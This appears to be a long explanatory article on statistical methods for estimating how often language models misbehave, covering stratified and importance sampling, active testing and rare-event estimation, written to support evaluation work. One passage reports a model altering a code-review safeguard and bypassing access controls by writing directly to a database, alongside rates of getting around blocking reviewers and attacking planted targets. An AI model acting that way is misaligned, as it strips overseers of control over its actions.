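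Forecasts from WildChat were much less accurate for behaviours involving agents and tools, such as lying about tools or falsely promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in six such categories as in the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all eight misconduct categories, which include those six, so the two figures presumably use different averages. Forecasts for the six were also significantly worse in a separate statistical test. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and very few resemble the long tasks people now give agents.

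Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, which makes it harder to tell a lie from a mistake. Without it, the average error for the misconduct categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The largest increase was in estimates of how often models concealed their uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

### When a selected test ranks models correctly

Sheahan and Carroll also found evidence that favours selected tests. They had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor. Although the two methods choose their cases very differently, their rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

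This result counts against the view that selected tests always misrank models. Models from different generations may differ in the same direction on almost every kind of case, so that the mix of cases hardly affects their ranking. Sheahan and Carroll offer two other explanations but don't know which is right. WildChat may detect a general tendency towards safe behaviour that extends to serious situations. Or Petri's overall scores may depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about the rare, serious failures that Petri's scenarios are meant to provoke.

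The agreement doesn't show that either ranking matches real use. Production rates for other companies' models are private, and for OpenAI's own models, WildChat's rankings within each category agreed only moderately with those from production. The researchers also had to infer some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates. GPT-5.4, the judge, might favour OpenAI's models. An older OpenAI model gave almost the same ranking when used as the judge, but it could share that preference. An overall ranking can also be right when the rankings for particular harms are wrong. For example, the hard prompts gave the wrong result for sexual content in GPT-5.2.

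### Both tests in later system cards

OpenAI still uses its selected tests and describes simulation as a complement to them. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports results from hard prompts, scenarios built to provoke misconduct, and a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on three of the scenarios and on the simulation.

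| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around a reviewer that has blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Receives a severe misconduct flag in simulated staff tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra improved on Sol by 70% or more in the scenarios, compared with 53% in the simulation. The simulation figure is based on 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The simulation also covers a wider range of misconduct than the scenarios, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

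Astra also got around restrictions in the simulation, which the zeros might seem to rule out. In one task, the model ran into a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code into a live system, and changed the safeguard to permit an exception. In another, it got around an application's access controls by writing directly to the database. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its scenarios does not mean the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

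The sample includes only tasks that used at least one tool and whose files OpenAI could recover, and the company considers the results more useful for judging risk from use by its own staff than by customers. The simulation was also less convincing than in the earlier study. A model asked to pick out the real version of a task chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% before. Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% for the mix of models in the original traffic. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

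OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same release cites the simulation as evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and the challenging requests as evidence that Astra is safer in "higher-risk scenarios". The challenging requests can support the second claim because it is about difficult cases rather than average use.

In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, also gave hard prompts their own section. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that such tests become more misleading over time and that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. If awareness also keeps rising in replayed tasks, the simulation will lose some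 of its advantage over the scenarios.

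## Sampling with known probabilities

An evaluator who samples conversations at random from ordinary traffic gets an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but uses most of the evaluation budget on conversations without failures. Survey statisticians have long handled a similar problem by over-sampling the cases of interest, recording each case's chance of selection, and giving the over-sampled cases less weight in the estimate.

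### Weighting failures by their chance of selection

The evaluator starts from a *sampling frame*, a list of every case that could enter the sample, such as a month of conversation logs. The *inclusion probability* of a case, written π, is its chance of entering the sample. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952, divides each sampled result by that probability:

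estimate = (1/N) Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

Here N is the number of cases in the frame, yᵢ is 1 if the model fails on case i and 0 if it passes, and the sum covers the sampled cases. A failure with an inclusion probability of 1 in 250 therefore counts as 250 failures. The estimate is right on average because each failing case has probability π of adding 1/π to the sum, which averages to one failure.

The evaluator has to know the selection probability π for every sampled case, and π has to be above zero for every case in the frame. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) derives the bias that results from breaking the second condition. If the selection rule ignores some cases, the estimated failure rate is too low on average by the number of failures among them divided by N, the number of cases in the frame. The paper is about choosing training data, but the same algebra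 applies to tests.

In the simplest design, the evaluator sorts the frame into groups, called strata, and samples at random within each. The formula then becomes the stratified estimator:

estimate = Σ pₕ × (failures found in stratum h / nₕ)

where pₕ is the stratum's share of the frame and nₕ is the number of cases sampled from it.

The invented chatbot's traffic is 98.9% ordinary, 1% borderline and 0.1% hostile. If the frame holds 100 million conversations and an evaluator draws 10,000 prompts at random within the strata, keeping the original 10/40/50 split, an ordinary conversation has a 1 in 98,900 chance of selection, a borderline one 1 in 250 and a hostile one 1 in 20. The unweighted failure rate for model A is still 10.4%, but the weighted estimate averages the true rate of 39.89 per 100,000.

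In practice a classifier would have to sort the conversations. Its mistakes would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it. If the classifier puts some hostile conversations in the ordinary stratum, the evaluator still has a chance of sampling them, and their failures count toward that stratum's failure rate.

### Why hand-picked prompts can't be reweighted

Sorting an existing set of hard prompts into categories and weighting each category by its share of real traffic corrects the proportions of the categories, but not the bias in how prompts were chosen within them. Suppose the set contains 1,000 borderline prompts, chosen because earlier models failed on them, and the new model fails on 10% of these. If borderline conversations make up 1% of traffic, the weighted estimate attributes 100 failures per 100,000 conversations to them. If the model actually fails in only 1% of borderline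 conversations, the true figure is 10.

To also correct for how the prompts were selected, the evaluator would need to know each prompt's probability of being picked. Nobody recorded those probabilities, and prompts that nobody thought of had no chance of being picked. Researchers who reweight volunteers to match a target population also lack selection probabilities, so they assume that people with the same measured traits respond alike. The equivalent assumption about prompts is hard to defend when someone selected them because they cause failures.

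Hand-picked cases can still be useful if they come from the frame. The evaluator can put them in their own stratum, test all of them, and sample the remaining conversations at random. Each hand-picked case then has an inclusion probability of 1 and represents only itself. If the model failed all 1,000 hand-picked cases in a frame of 100 million conversations, they would add 1 failure per 100,000 conversations to the estimated rate. Invented prompts are not in the frame, so they cannot be counted in the rate.

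Farquhar and colleagues suggest another way to keep using a preferred selection rule. The evaluator picks a case at random with some small probability and otherwise takes the one the rule recommends, so every case has a known, positive chance of selection at each draw.

### The best sample for measuring a rate

Correct weights remove the bias, but the estimate may still be imprecise. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true rate by chance. For a stratified sample it is

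standard error = √( Σ pₕ² rₕ(1 − rₕ) / nₕ )

where rₕ is the failure rate in stratum h. Because the stratum's share is squared, a large stratum with a small sample can dominate the error even if failures there are very rare.

The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that, for a fixed number of prompts, the standard error is smallest when nₕ is proportional to pₕ√(rₕ(1 − rₕ)), the stratum's share multiplied by the spread of its results. The table shows the results of applying this rule and four others to model A, with 10,000 prompts each time.

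| How the evaluator divides the prompts | Ordinary | Borderline | Hostile | Failures found, on average | Standard error per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 9,890 | about 100 | about 10 | 4 | 20 |
| Hostile prompts only | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 2,000 | no valid estimate |
| The 10/40/50 split | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 1,040 | 31 |
| In proportion to expected failures | 2,479 | 2,507 | 5,014 | 1,028 | 20 |
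| Neyman allocation | 8,764 | 882 | 354 | 81 | 11 |

The 10/40/50 split finds 260 times as many failures as a simple random sample but measures their rate less precisely, because it draws only 1,000 prompts from the ordinary conversations that make up nearly all of the traffic. Neyman allocation assigns about 88% of the sample to ordinary conversations, 9% to borderline prompts and 3.5% to hostile ones. A simple random sample would need about 31,000 prompts to match the precision of Neyman allocation.

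The best sample for finding failures is therefore different from the best one for measuring their rate. An evaluator who wants to do both could sample in proportion to expected failures. This finds almost as many failures as the 10/40/50 split and estimates the rate exactly as precisely as simple random sampling. Drawing a separate sample for each purpose would be easier to explain.

Neyman's rule depends on failure rates that the evaluator has to guess or estimate from a pilot, but a poor guess may increase the standard error only slightly. Model B, the successor that fails five times as often in ordinary conversations, has a standard error of 23.9 under the allocation designed for model A and 23.4 under its own best allocation. The improvement over a simple random sample is smaller for B than for A, however, because B's standard error under simple random sampling would be only 26.

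Even with an efficient design, a sample may be too small to compare two models. Model B has about 30 more failures per 100,000 conversations than model A, but with 10,000 prompts per model, the estimate of this difference would have a standard error of 26. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the evaluator would need about 63,000 prompts per model under this allocation, or 98,000 with simple random sampling.

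The usual margin of error can also be far too small when failures are this rare. Under the 10/40/50 split, the 1,000 ordinary prompts produce no failures about 90% of the time. The estimate is then around 30 per 100,000, with a margin of about 3 either way, because the standard formula treats the ordinary failure rate as exactly zero. The true rate of 40 is well outside that range. When one ordinary failure turns up, the estimate jumps to about 129. Evaluators need an interval that allows for failures they haven't seen, particularly in the largest stratum.

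### A working example at Pinterest

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the social network Pinterest samples content every day to estimate what share of that day's views went to content that broke a given policy. An item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by a risk score from the company's safety models, plus a small constant so that no viewed item has a zero chance. A language model judges the sampled items. The risk score affects only which items the model judges, and the estimator divides by each item's selection probability.

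Compared with sampling by views alone, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas. Precision improved by less in a simulation where 0.5% of items broke the rules, with the score narrowing the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score, which favours risky items more strongly, narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items with very large weights then had too much influence on the estimate.

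The simulation also tested a risk score that had become less accurate. Even when the score was severely degraded, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the interval became 63% wider. An outdated risk score therefore makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

Errors in the verdicts are more serious because the weights multiply them too. In the invented example, a grader with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly report about 10 failures among the 1,000 ordinary prompts. Each would count for 98,900 conversations, adding about 990 per 100,000 to a true rate of 40. Dobi and colleagues recheck a random subsample drawn from the same design, so that they measure the grader's errors on the mix of content those errors affect. When a rate rises unexpectedly, they also send human experts the violations that most influence the estimate.

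### Screening everything, then reviewing a random share

*Two-phase sampling* suits an evaluator who has a cheap classifier and a few expensive experts. The classifier screens every conversation, and the experts review random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged ones. This is stratified sampling with the classifier's verdict as the strata:

harm rate = (N₁a₁ + N₂a₂) / N

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations, and a₁ and a₂ are the shares of each sample that the experts find harmful. Reviewing some unflagged conversations avoids verification bias.

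In the earlier example of a million conversations, a classifier flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. If experts read 10,000 conversations at random, they would estimate a rate of 10 per 100,000 with a standard error of 10, making the estimate almost useless. If they instead read about 3,050 flagged and 6,950 unflagged conversations, the split given by Neyman's rule, the standard error would fall to about 3.

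More than two-thirds of the reviews go to conversations that the classifier passed, although only about one in 200,000 of these is harmful. About 97% of the time, experts would find none of the harms it missed, and the estimate would be roughly 9.5. If an evaluator skipped these reviews, the estimate would depend on an untested assumption that the classifier misses very little.

The experts should not know which conversations the classifier flagged. Pavlou and colleagues warn that doctors who know a patient has tested positive may search more carefully for signs of disease, which could make the test look better than it is.

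### Nested case-control sampling in medicine

Medical researchers sometimes have the opposite problem, where they already know who has the disease but the new test is expensive. In a *nested case-control* study, they start with a defined group of patients who have all had the definitive examination, then run the new test on everyone with the disease and on a random sample of those without it. Researchers can't calculate the sampling fractions in an ordinary case-control study, because its patients come from a population of unknown size.

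*Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* (Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2008) tried the design on 1,295 patients whose doctors suspected a blood clot in the leg. Ultrasound found clots in 289 of them. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples of the other 1,006 patients and calculated the accuracy of a blood test called D-dimer.

| | Clot | No clot | Share of abnormal results that were correct |
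|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal D-dimer, all patients | 271 of 289 | 621 of 1,006 | 30% |
| Abnormal D-dimer, nested sample without weights | 271 of 289 | 178 of 289 | 60% |
| Same sample, with each clot-free patient counted 3.48 times | 271 | about 620 | 30% |

The weight of 3.48 is 1,006 divided by 289. Omitting it doubles the estimate of the test's positive predictive value. With the weight applied, 578 blood tests gave the same result as 1,295, although results varied more in smaller samples. *Comparison of approaches to estimate confidence intervals of post-test probabilities* recommends the design especially for rare diseases, costly tests and stored samples. *Which patients to sample in clinical cohort studies* describes a related design, called case-cohort, which starts with a random sample of the whole group and adds every remaining patient who had the outcome.

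An AI developer could use nested sampling to check an expensive new grader against an archive that people have already reviewed in full. The grader would judge every harmful conversation and a random share of the harmless ones. The design doesn't help a developer who has no such archive, because it reduces the number of grader runs, not the number of human reviews.

### Letting a model choose what to label

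In *active testing*, the evaluator uses a surrogate model to choose cases one at a time, and can adjust the choices as results come in. The surrogate predicts where the tested model will do badly. The evaluator starts with a pool of N unlabelled cases and a budget of M labels. In a safety test, a label would be an expert's verdict on a response.

Because each choice can depend on earlier results, the overall inclusion probabilities are difficult to calculate. Farquhar and colleagues devised an estimator that needs only the chance of each pick at the moment it was made:

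estimate = (1/M) Σ vₘLₘ

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [ 1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1 ]

Lₘ is the result for the m-th case, for example 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and qₘ is the evaluator's probability of picking it from the N − m + 1 cases then remaining. If every remaining case was equally likely to be picked, the weight vₘ is 1 and the estimate is a plain average. If the budget is small compared with the pool, a case that was twice as likely as average to be picked gets a weight of about one half.

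Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) used this estimator on image classifiers in *Active Testing*. Their method needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler datasets and about half as many on a harder one. Kossen and colleagues suggest picking cases in proportion to their expected loss. But when results are pass or fail, this rule finds many failures without being more precise than random sampling (see the table above). Picking cases in proportion to the square root of their chance of failure is nearly as precise as Neyman allocation.

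The surrogate has to predict errors that the tested model doesn't. In one of Kossen and colleagues' experiments, selecting test cases by a classifier's own uncertainty worked worse than selecting them at random, presumably because the classifier was confident in some of its mistakes. Selecting them with a different kind of model worked better, even when that model was no more accurate than the classifier.

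Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for language models. They gave a small surrogate model a few labelled examples and never retrained it. On four text-classification tasks, including one on hate speech, the method lowered the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling.

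The method failed when the larger surrogate guided tests of an equally large model on film reviews, because some reviews had incorrect labels. Of the 45 examples on which the tested model appeared to do worst, 75% were mislabeled, and the method worked once the researchers removed the suspicious examples. A safety evaluator couldn't simply discard surprising failures, since some would be real, so experts would have to check the labels.

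Active testing has been less successful with written answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the estimator of Farquhar and colleagues to such answers, but it did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to extreme weights, which arise when a question is easy for the surrogate but the tested model fails it.

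Suppose an evaluator labels 10,000 conversations and the true failure rate is 0.04%. One failure with a weight of 100 would add one percentage point to the estimate, 25 times the true rate. If the evaluator picked cases completely at random 20% of the time, every weight would stay below about 5 in a large pool, so no single failure could add more than about 0.05 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues instead returned to stratified sampling. They asked a smaller model each question 10 times, grouped the questions by how much its answers disagreed in meaning, and used the disagreement to approximate Neyman's rule. This reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 28%, depending on the benchmark. In one experiment, perfect knowledge of the spread within each stratum would have reduced the error by only about one percentage point more, so reducing the number of labels further would have required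 better strata.

These savings come from tests of knowledge and classification, where errors are fairly common. The savings could be larger for rare safety failures, as the invented example suggests, but only if the evaluator can tell in advance which conversations are risky.

### Correcting a cheap grader with expert labels

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the cheap grader's verdicts in the estimate itself. The grader judges a very large random sample, experts judge a small one, and the evaluator subtracts the grader's average error:

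estimate = mean grader verdict on the large sample + mean of (expert verdict − grader verdict) on the small sample

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's corrected benchmark predictions work the same way. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proves that the resulting confidence intervals are valid without any assumption about the predicting model. However, both samples have to come from the same population, so experts can't choose which conversations to check unless the evaluator applies weights.

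A bad grader can make the estimate much less precise. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) acknowledges that the original method's intervals can be wider than those from the expert labels alone, and it tunes how much the estimate relies on the grader. At the best setting, the variance (the square of the standard error) falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts'.

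*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people 68% of the time about which of two chatbot answers was better. If both verdicts were equally common, the correlation would be 0.37. The original method would then increase the variance by 27%, while the tuned version would reduce it by 13%.

High accuracy does not guarantee a high correlation when harm is rare. For the classifier with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate, the next table shows how many expert reviews each method would need to match 10,000 random reviews with no classifier, assuming the classifier has screened a much larger sample.

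| Method | 10% of responses harmful | 1 in 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reviews alone | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | about 1,600 | about 990,000 |
| Tuned version | about 1,500 | about 9,900 |
| Two-phase sampling with the best split | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

On a set of hard prompts, where failures are common, prediction-powered inference reduces the number of expert labels needed by about 85%. In ordinary traffic, the same classifier flags about 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and the tuned method reduces the number of labels by just 1%. Two-phase sampling still works in ordinary traffic because it directs experts to the flagged conversations, which contain most of the harm. When failures are rare, the evaluator gains far more by using the classifier to choose which conversations experts read than by using it to adjust the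 average of their labels.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines the two uses by adding the correction to active testing and selecting cases where the remaining error is likely to be large. The method needed fewer labels than existing ones on image classification and on predicting numbers from tables of data, but it has the same weakness if the predictions are poor. When predicted and true losses vary by similar amounts, the full correction helps only if their correlation is above about 0.5, while half the correction helps above about 0.25.

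Evaluators can study a model's rare responses to a single prompt by applying similar weights to its possible responses, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does.

### When the traffic changes

These methods all estimate the failure rate in the frame, which may not match the traffic after release. If hostile conversations double from 0.1% to 0.2% of traffic, model A's true rate rises from 40 to about 60 per 100,000, but an estimate that uses the old shares stays at 40. The evaluator can correct the estimate without testing more prompts by using the same classifier to count the conversations in each stratum of recent traffic. If users start making new kinds of requests within a stratum, its failure rate may change too, and the evaluator can detect that only by testing a new sample.

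Weighting cannot correct for strata that the logs leave out, such as the temporary chats missing from OpenAI's simulation. The evaluator must either limit the claim to traffic in the sampling frame or justify an assumption about the missing traffic.

### What a report should state

Readers can judge an estimated failure rate only if they know how the evaluator drew the sample. The table lists what a report should state, with the Neyman design for the invented chatbot as an example.

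| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target population | All consumer conversations in the month after release |
| Sampling frame | 100 million conversations from the month before release, from users who allow this use of their data |
| Selection rule | A classifier sorted the frame into three strata, and the evaluator sampled at random within each |
| Inclusion probabilities | About 1 in 11,300 ordinary, 1 in 1,130 borderline and 1 in 280 hostile conversations |
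| Exclusions | Temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and 120 sampled prompts that the evaluator could not replay |
| Uncertainty | 40 failures per 100,000 with a standard error of 11, plus the measured error rates of the grader |

Medicine has standard tools for studies of diagnostic accuracy. The STARD checklist (Standards for the Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy studies) helps researchers describe their methods fully, and QUADAS-2 helps readers judge whether a study is biased. According to Pavlou and colleagues, QUADAS-2 covers four areas: patient selection, the test under study, the reference standard, and the flow and timing of patients through the study. In an AI evaluation, the equivalents would be the selection of prompts, the automated grader, the human verdicts used to check it, and any cases that dropped out or were treated differently.

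Medical studies seldom need to report unequal inclusion probabilities, because they rarely have a list of all eligible patients to sample from. Many instead enrol every eligible patient who arrives during a set period, which at least stops researchers from choosing among them. Pavlou and colleagues cite an analysis in which studies that did not enrol patients this way overstated diagnostic accuracy by 50%. AI developers have an advantage over medical researchers because they can use their logs as a sampling frame. Outside evaluators usually can't access those logs, so they depend on what the developer reports.

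Pinterest stores the sampled items, their weights and the policy and grader versions for every daily run, but keeps its absolute violation rates for sensitive policies confidential. An AI developer that wants to keep its traffic confidential could still publish the number of failures and the sample size for each stratum. Customers could then recalculate the rate for their own mix of users. If 1% of a customer's conversations were hostile, 1% were borderline and the rest were ordinary, model A would fail in about 220 of every 100,000 conversations, over five times the developer's figure.

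## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

A model that sometimes fails can pass every case in a random sample. If its failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

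By the same rule, 100,000 clean conversations rule out only failure rates above about 3 per 100,000. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a failure in 3 of every 100,000 replies would mean about 75,000 failures daily. An evaluator would need three million clean conversations to lower the bound to one in a million. The bound also holds only if the grader catches every failure, and it doubles if the grader catches only half.

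Measuring the rate of a rare failure takes even more data than ruling that rate out. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million runs. An evaluator who can't tell in advance which conversations to over-sample can use methods that search for failures and track how probable they are.

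### Rare outputs in small models

Wu and Hilton (2024) first set out this problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a model produces a given output when its inputs come from a precisely defined distribution. To check their estimates, they used very small models and a simple target: the model picking one particular token (a word or part of a word) next. They ran about four billion random inputs for each model and distribution, then chose targets with true rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model runs, too few for random sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

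The best methods used *importance sampling*. They drew inputs from a distribution in which the target output was more common, then weighted the results to correct for this, as in stratified sampling. These methods outperformed one that extrapolated from the model's internal activity on random inputs.

Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if the search finds no input that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that searches over inputs often give estimates of zero for the rarest outputs, while the method based on internal activity tends to overestimate.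 Overestimates waste auditing effort, but underestimates can hide a real danger, and the best method in their tests depended on how heavily they penalised underestimates.

### Sampling answers from a failure-prone copy

A model can also fail by chance on a prompt that it usually handles safely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate how often this happens for one prompt at a time. The evaluator draws k answers from a copy of the model that fails more often, then calculates

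estimate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge finds answer xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model gives that answer with probability p(xᵢ), and the copy with probability q(xᵢ). The evaluator can calculate both from the probabilities the models assign to each token, but this requires access to the model's weights.

Suppose the original model answers a prompt harmfully once in 10,000 times, and the copy makes every harmful answer 5,000 times as likely. Half of the copy's answers are then harmful, and each has a weight of 1/5,000. If 250 of 500 answers are harmful, the estimate is 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 4% of the estimate. With 500 answers from the original model, the evaluator would see no harmful answers 95% of the time.

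The estimate is right on average only if the copy has some chance of giving each harmful answer the original could give. This condition, which the paper calls shared support, plays the same role as the rule that every case in a sampling frame must have a positive inclusion probability.

The researchers first showed why one answer per prompt is not enough. They gave five models 313 harmful queries without any jailbreak. The table shows the share of queries that drew a harmful answer on a single try and the share that drew at least one in 10,000 tries.

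| Model | Single answer | At least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% counts every query for which at least one of its 10,000 answers was unsafe, so it does not measure how often answers are unsafe. The columns differ in how the answers were generated as well as in the number of tries. For the single answer, the model took its most probable token at every step, while the 10,000 answers were random draws.

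The judge's errors can also distort the results. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a model that never failed would appear to give at least one harmful answer to about 63% of queries. The same judge flagged answers to far fewer queries for Olmo, so a uniform false-alarm rate can't explain most of the Llama result. The judge could still make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

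Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 random answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, it could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. If a query's true rate of harmful answers is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 random answers have a 37% chance of including no harmful ones, and the researchers excluded queries where this happened from the comparison. For the remaining queries with that true rate, random sampling would overstate it by an average of 58%.

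Each estimate also applies to only one wording of the prompt. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the queries 25 times each, without trying to trick the target. The chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query, Phi-4's estimated chance rose from less than one in a million to 19% with the rewording that had the highest estimate. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such differences somewhat, but random sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

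### Harmful answers that the copy seldom gives

Shared support does not guarantee a good estimate from a realistic number of samples. Suppose again that the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 times, but that its harmful answers are of two equally common kinds. The copy gives the first kind half the time and the second only once in a million times. An evaluator who draws 500 answers will almost always see only the first kind and report about half the true rate. About once in 2,000 attempts, the sample will include an answer of the second kind, which has a weight of 50 and raises the estimate to about 10%, roughly 1,000 times too high. These errors balance out on average over many attempts, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong.

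The sampled answers will not reveal the problem either. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) write in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". Their version of importance sampling was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling for some outputs rarer than one in 10 million. These were simple events in models small enough for the researchers to establish the true rates separately. Even so, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or about 16-fold.

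Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested the earlier method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per estimate. The method's average estimates were off by 31% for disinformation, 44% for hate and harassment, and 129% for illegal goods. These poor results may reflect how they tuned the method. It is meant to sample from a copy of the model that fails more often than the original, but in the first two categories the copy's answers were harmful less often.

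Their alternative samples only from the original model. It starts many answers at once and pauses at intervals to duplicate the unfinished answers that seem headed for a failure and drop some of the others. Each answer has a weight that records how much probability it represents. On the same three categories, the method's errors were 14%, 16% and 26%.

This approach has a clearer advantage over importance sampling when evaluators later broaden their definition of failure. In an experiment with a small story-writing model, Liu, Didier and colleagues tuned both methods to find very toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. The true rate under the broader definition was 28.9 per 100,000. One version of this approach gave an estimate of 28.5, while importance sampling gave 12.1 because the copy seldom wrote the milder stories that now counted as failures.

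Importance sampling can also work over prompts, as in the original study of small models. Kim and colleagues used templates for maths problems, each with about 100,000 versions that differed in names and numbers. Their method learned which values caused errors and tested those more often. They also chose some versions uniformly to prevent any weight from becoming too large. For one model and template, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many runs as their method.

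Savings that large are possible because errors cluster. On one template, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. However, Kim and colleagues left out model-template combinations with too few observed failures to study, so their savings come from cases where failures were common enough to find.

### Subset simulation

Another way to reach a rare failure is through milder versions of it. *Subset simulation*, a method from engineering, breaks one very small probability into a product of larger ones:

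P(severe) = P(mild) × P(moderate, given mild) × P(severe, given moderate)

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied it to responses that run on for too long or repeat themselves. They first run 1,000 random prompts and set a threshold at the length that the longest tenth of the responses reach. They keep the 100 prompts that produced those responses and generate 900 more by making small random changes to them, rejecting any change that takes the response back below the threshold. The longest tenth of the new set gives the next threshold, and the process repeats until the threshold reaches the target length.

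If s steps each keep a tenth of the prompts, and n_F of the last N responses reach the target, then

estimate = 0.1ˢ × n_F / N

With four steps and a last share of 0.3, the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or 3 in 100,000. This takes 1,000 + 4 × 900, or 4,600, model runs. The same number of random prompts would usually produce no failures.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then to 8,118. About a third of the last set reached the 20,000-token target, which gives a rate of about 3 in 10,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, reached the target for 1.3% of prompts. The method needs only a model's responses, so outside evaluators can use it on commercial systems.

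These figures are weak evidence about ordinary use, because no user wrote the prompts. The method turns random numbers into strings of tokens, using a small language model's internal map of its vocabulary. Each small model gives a different distribution of prompts, and switching models can change the estimated rate by up to two orders of magnitude. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 produced over-long responses to 54.5% of prompts from one distribution and 0.9% from another. The prompts were odd enough that the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. Eshra and colleagues warn that the results should be treated as controlled measurements, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

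The size of the difference between models also varied with the prompts. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning was more repetitive than Qwen3.8-27B under both prompt distributions the researchers tried, by a factor of about 1.2 under one and 7 under the other.

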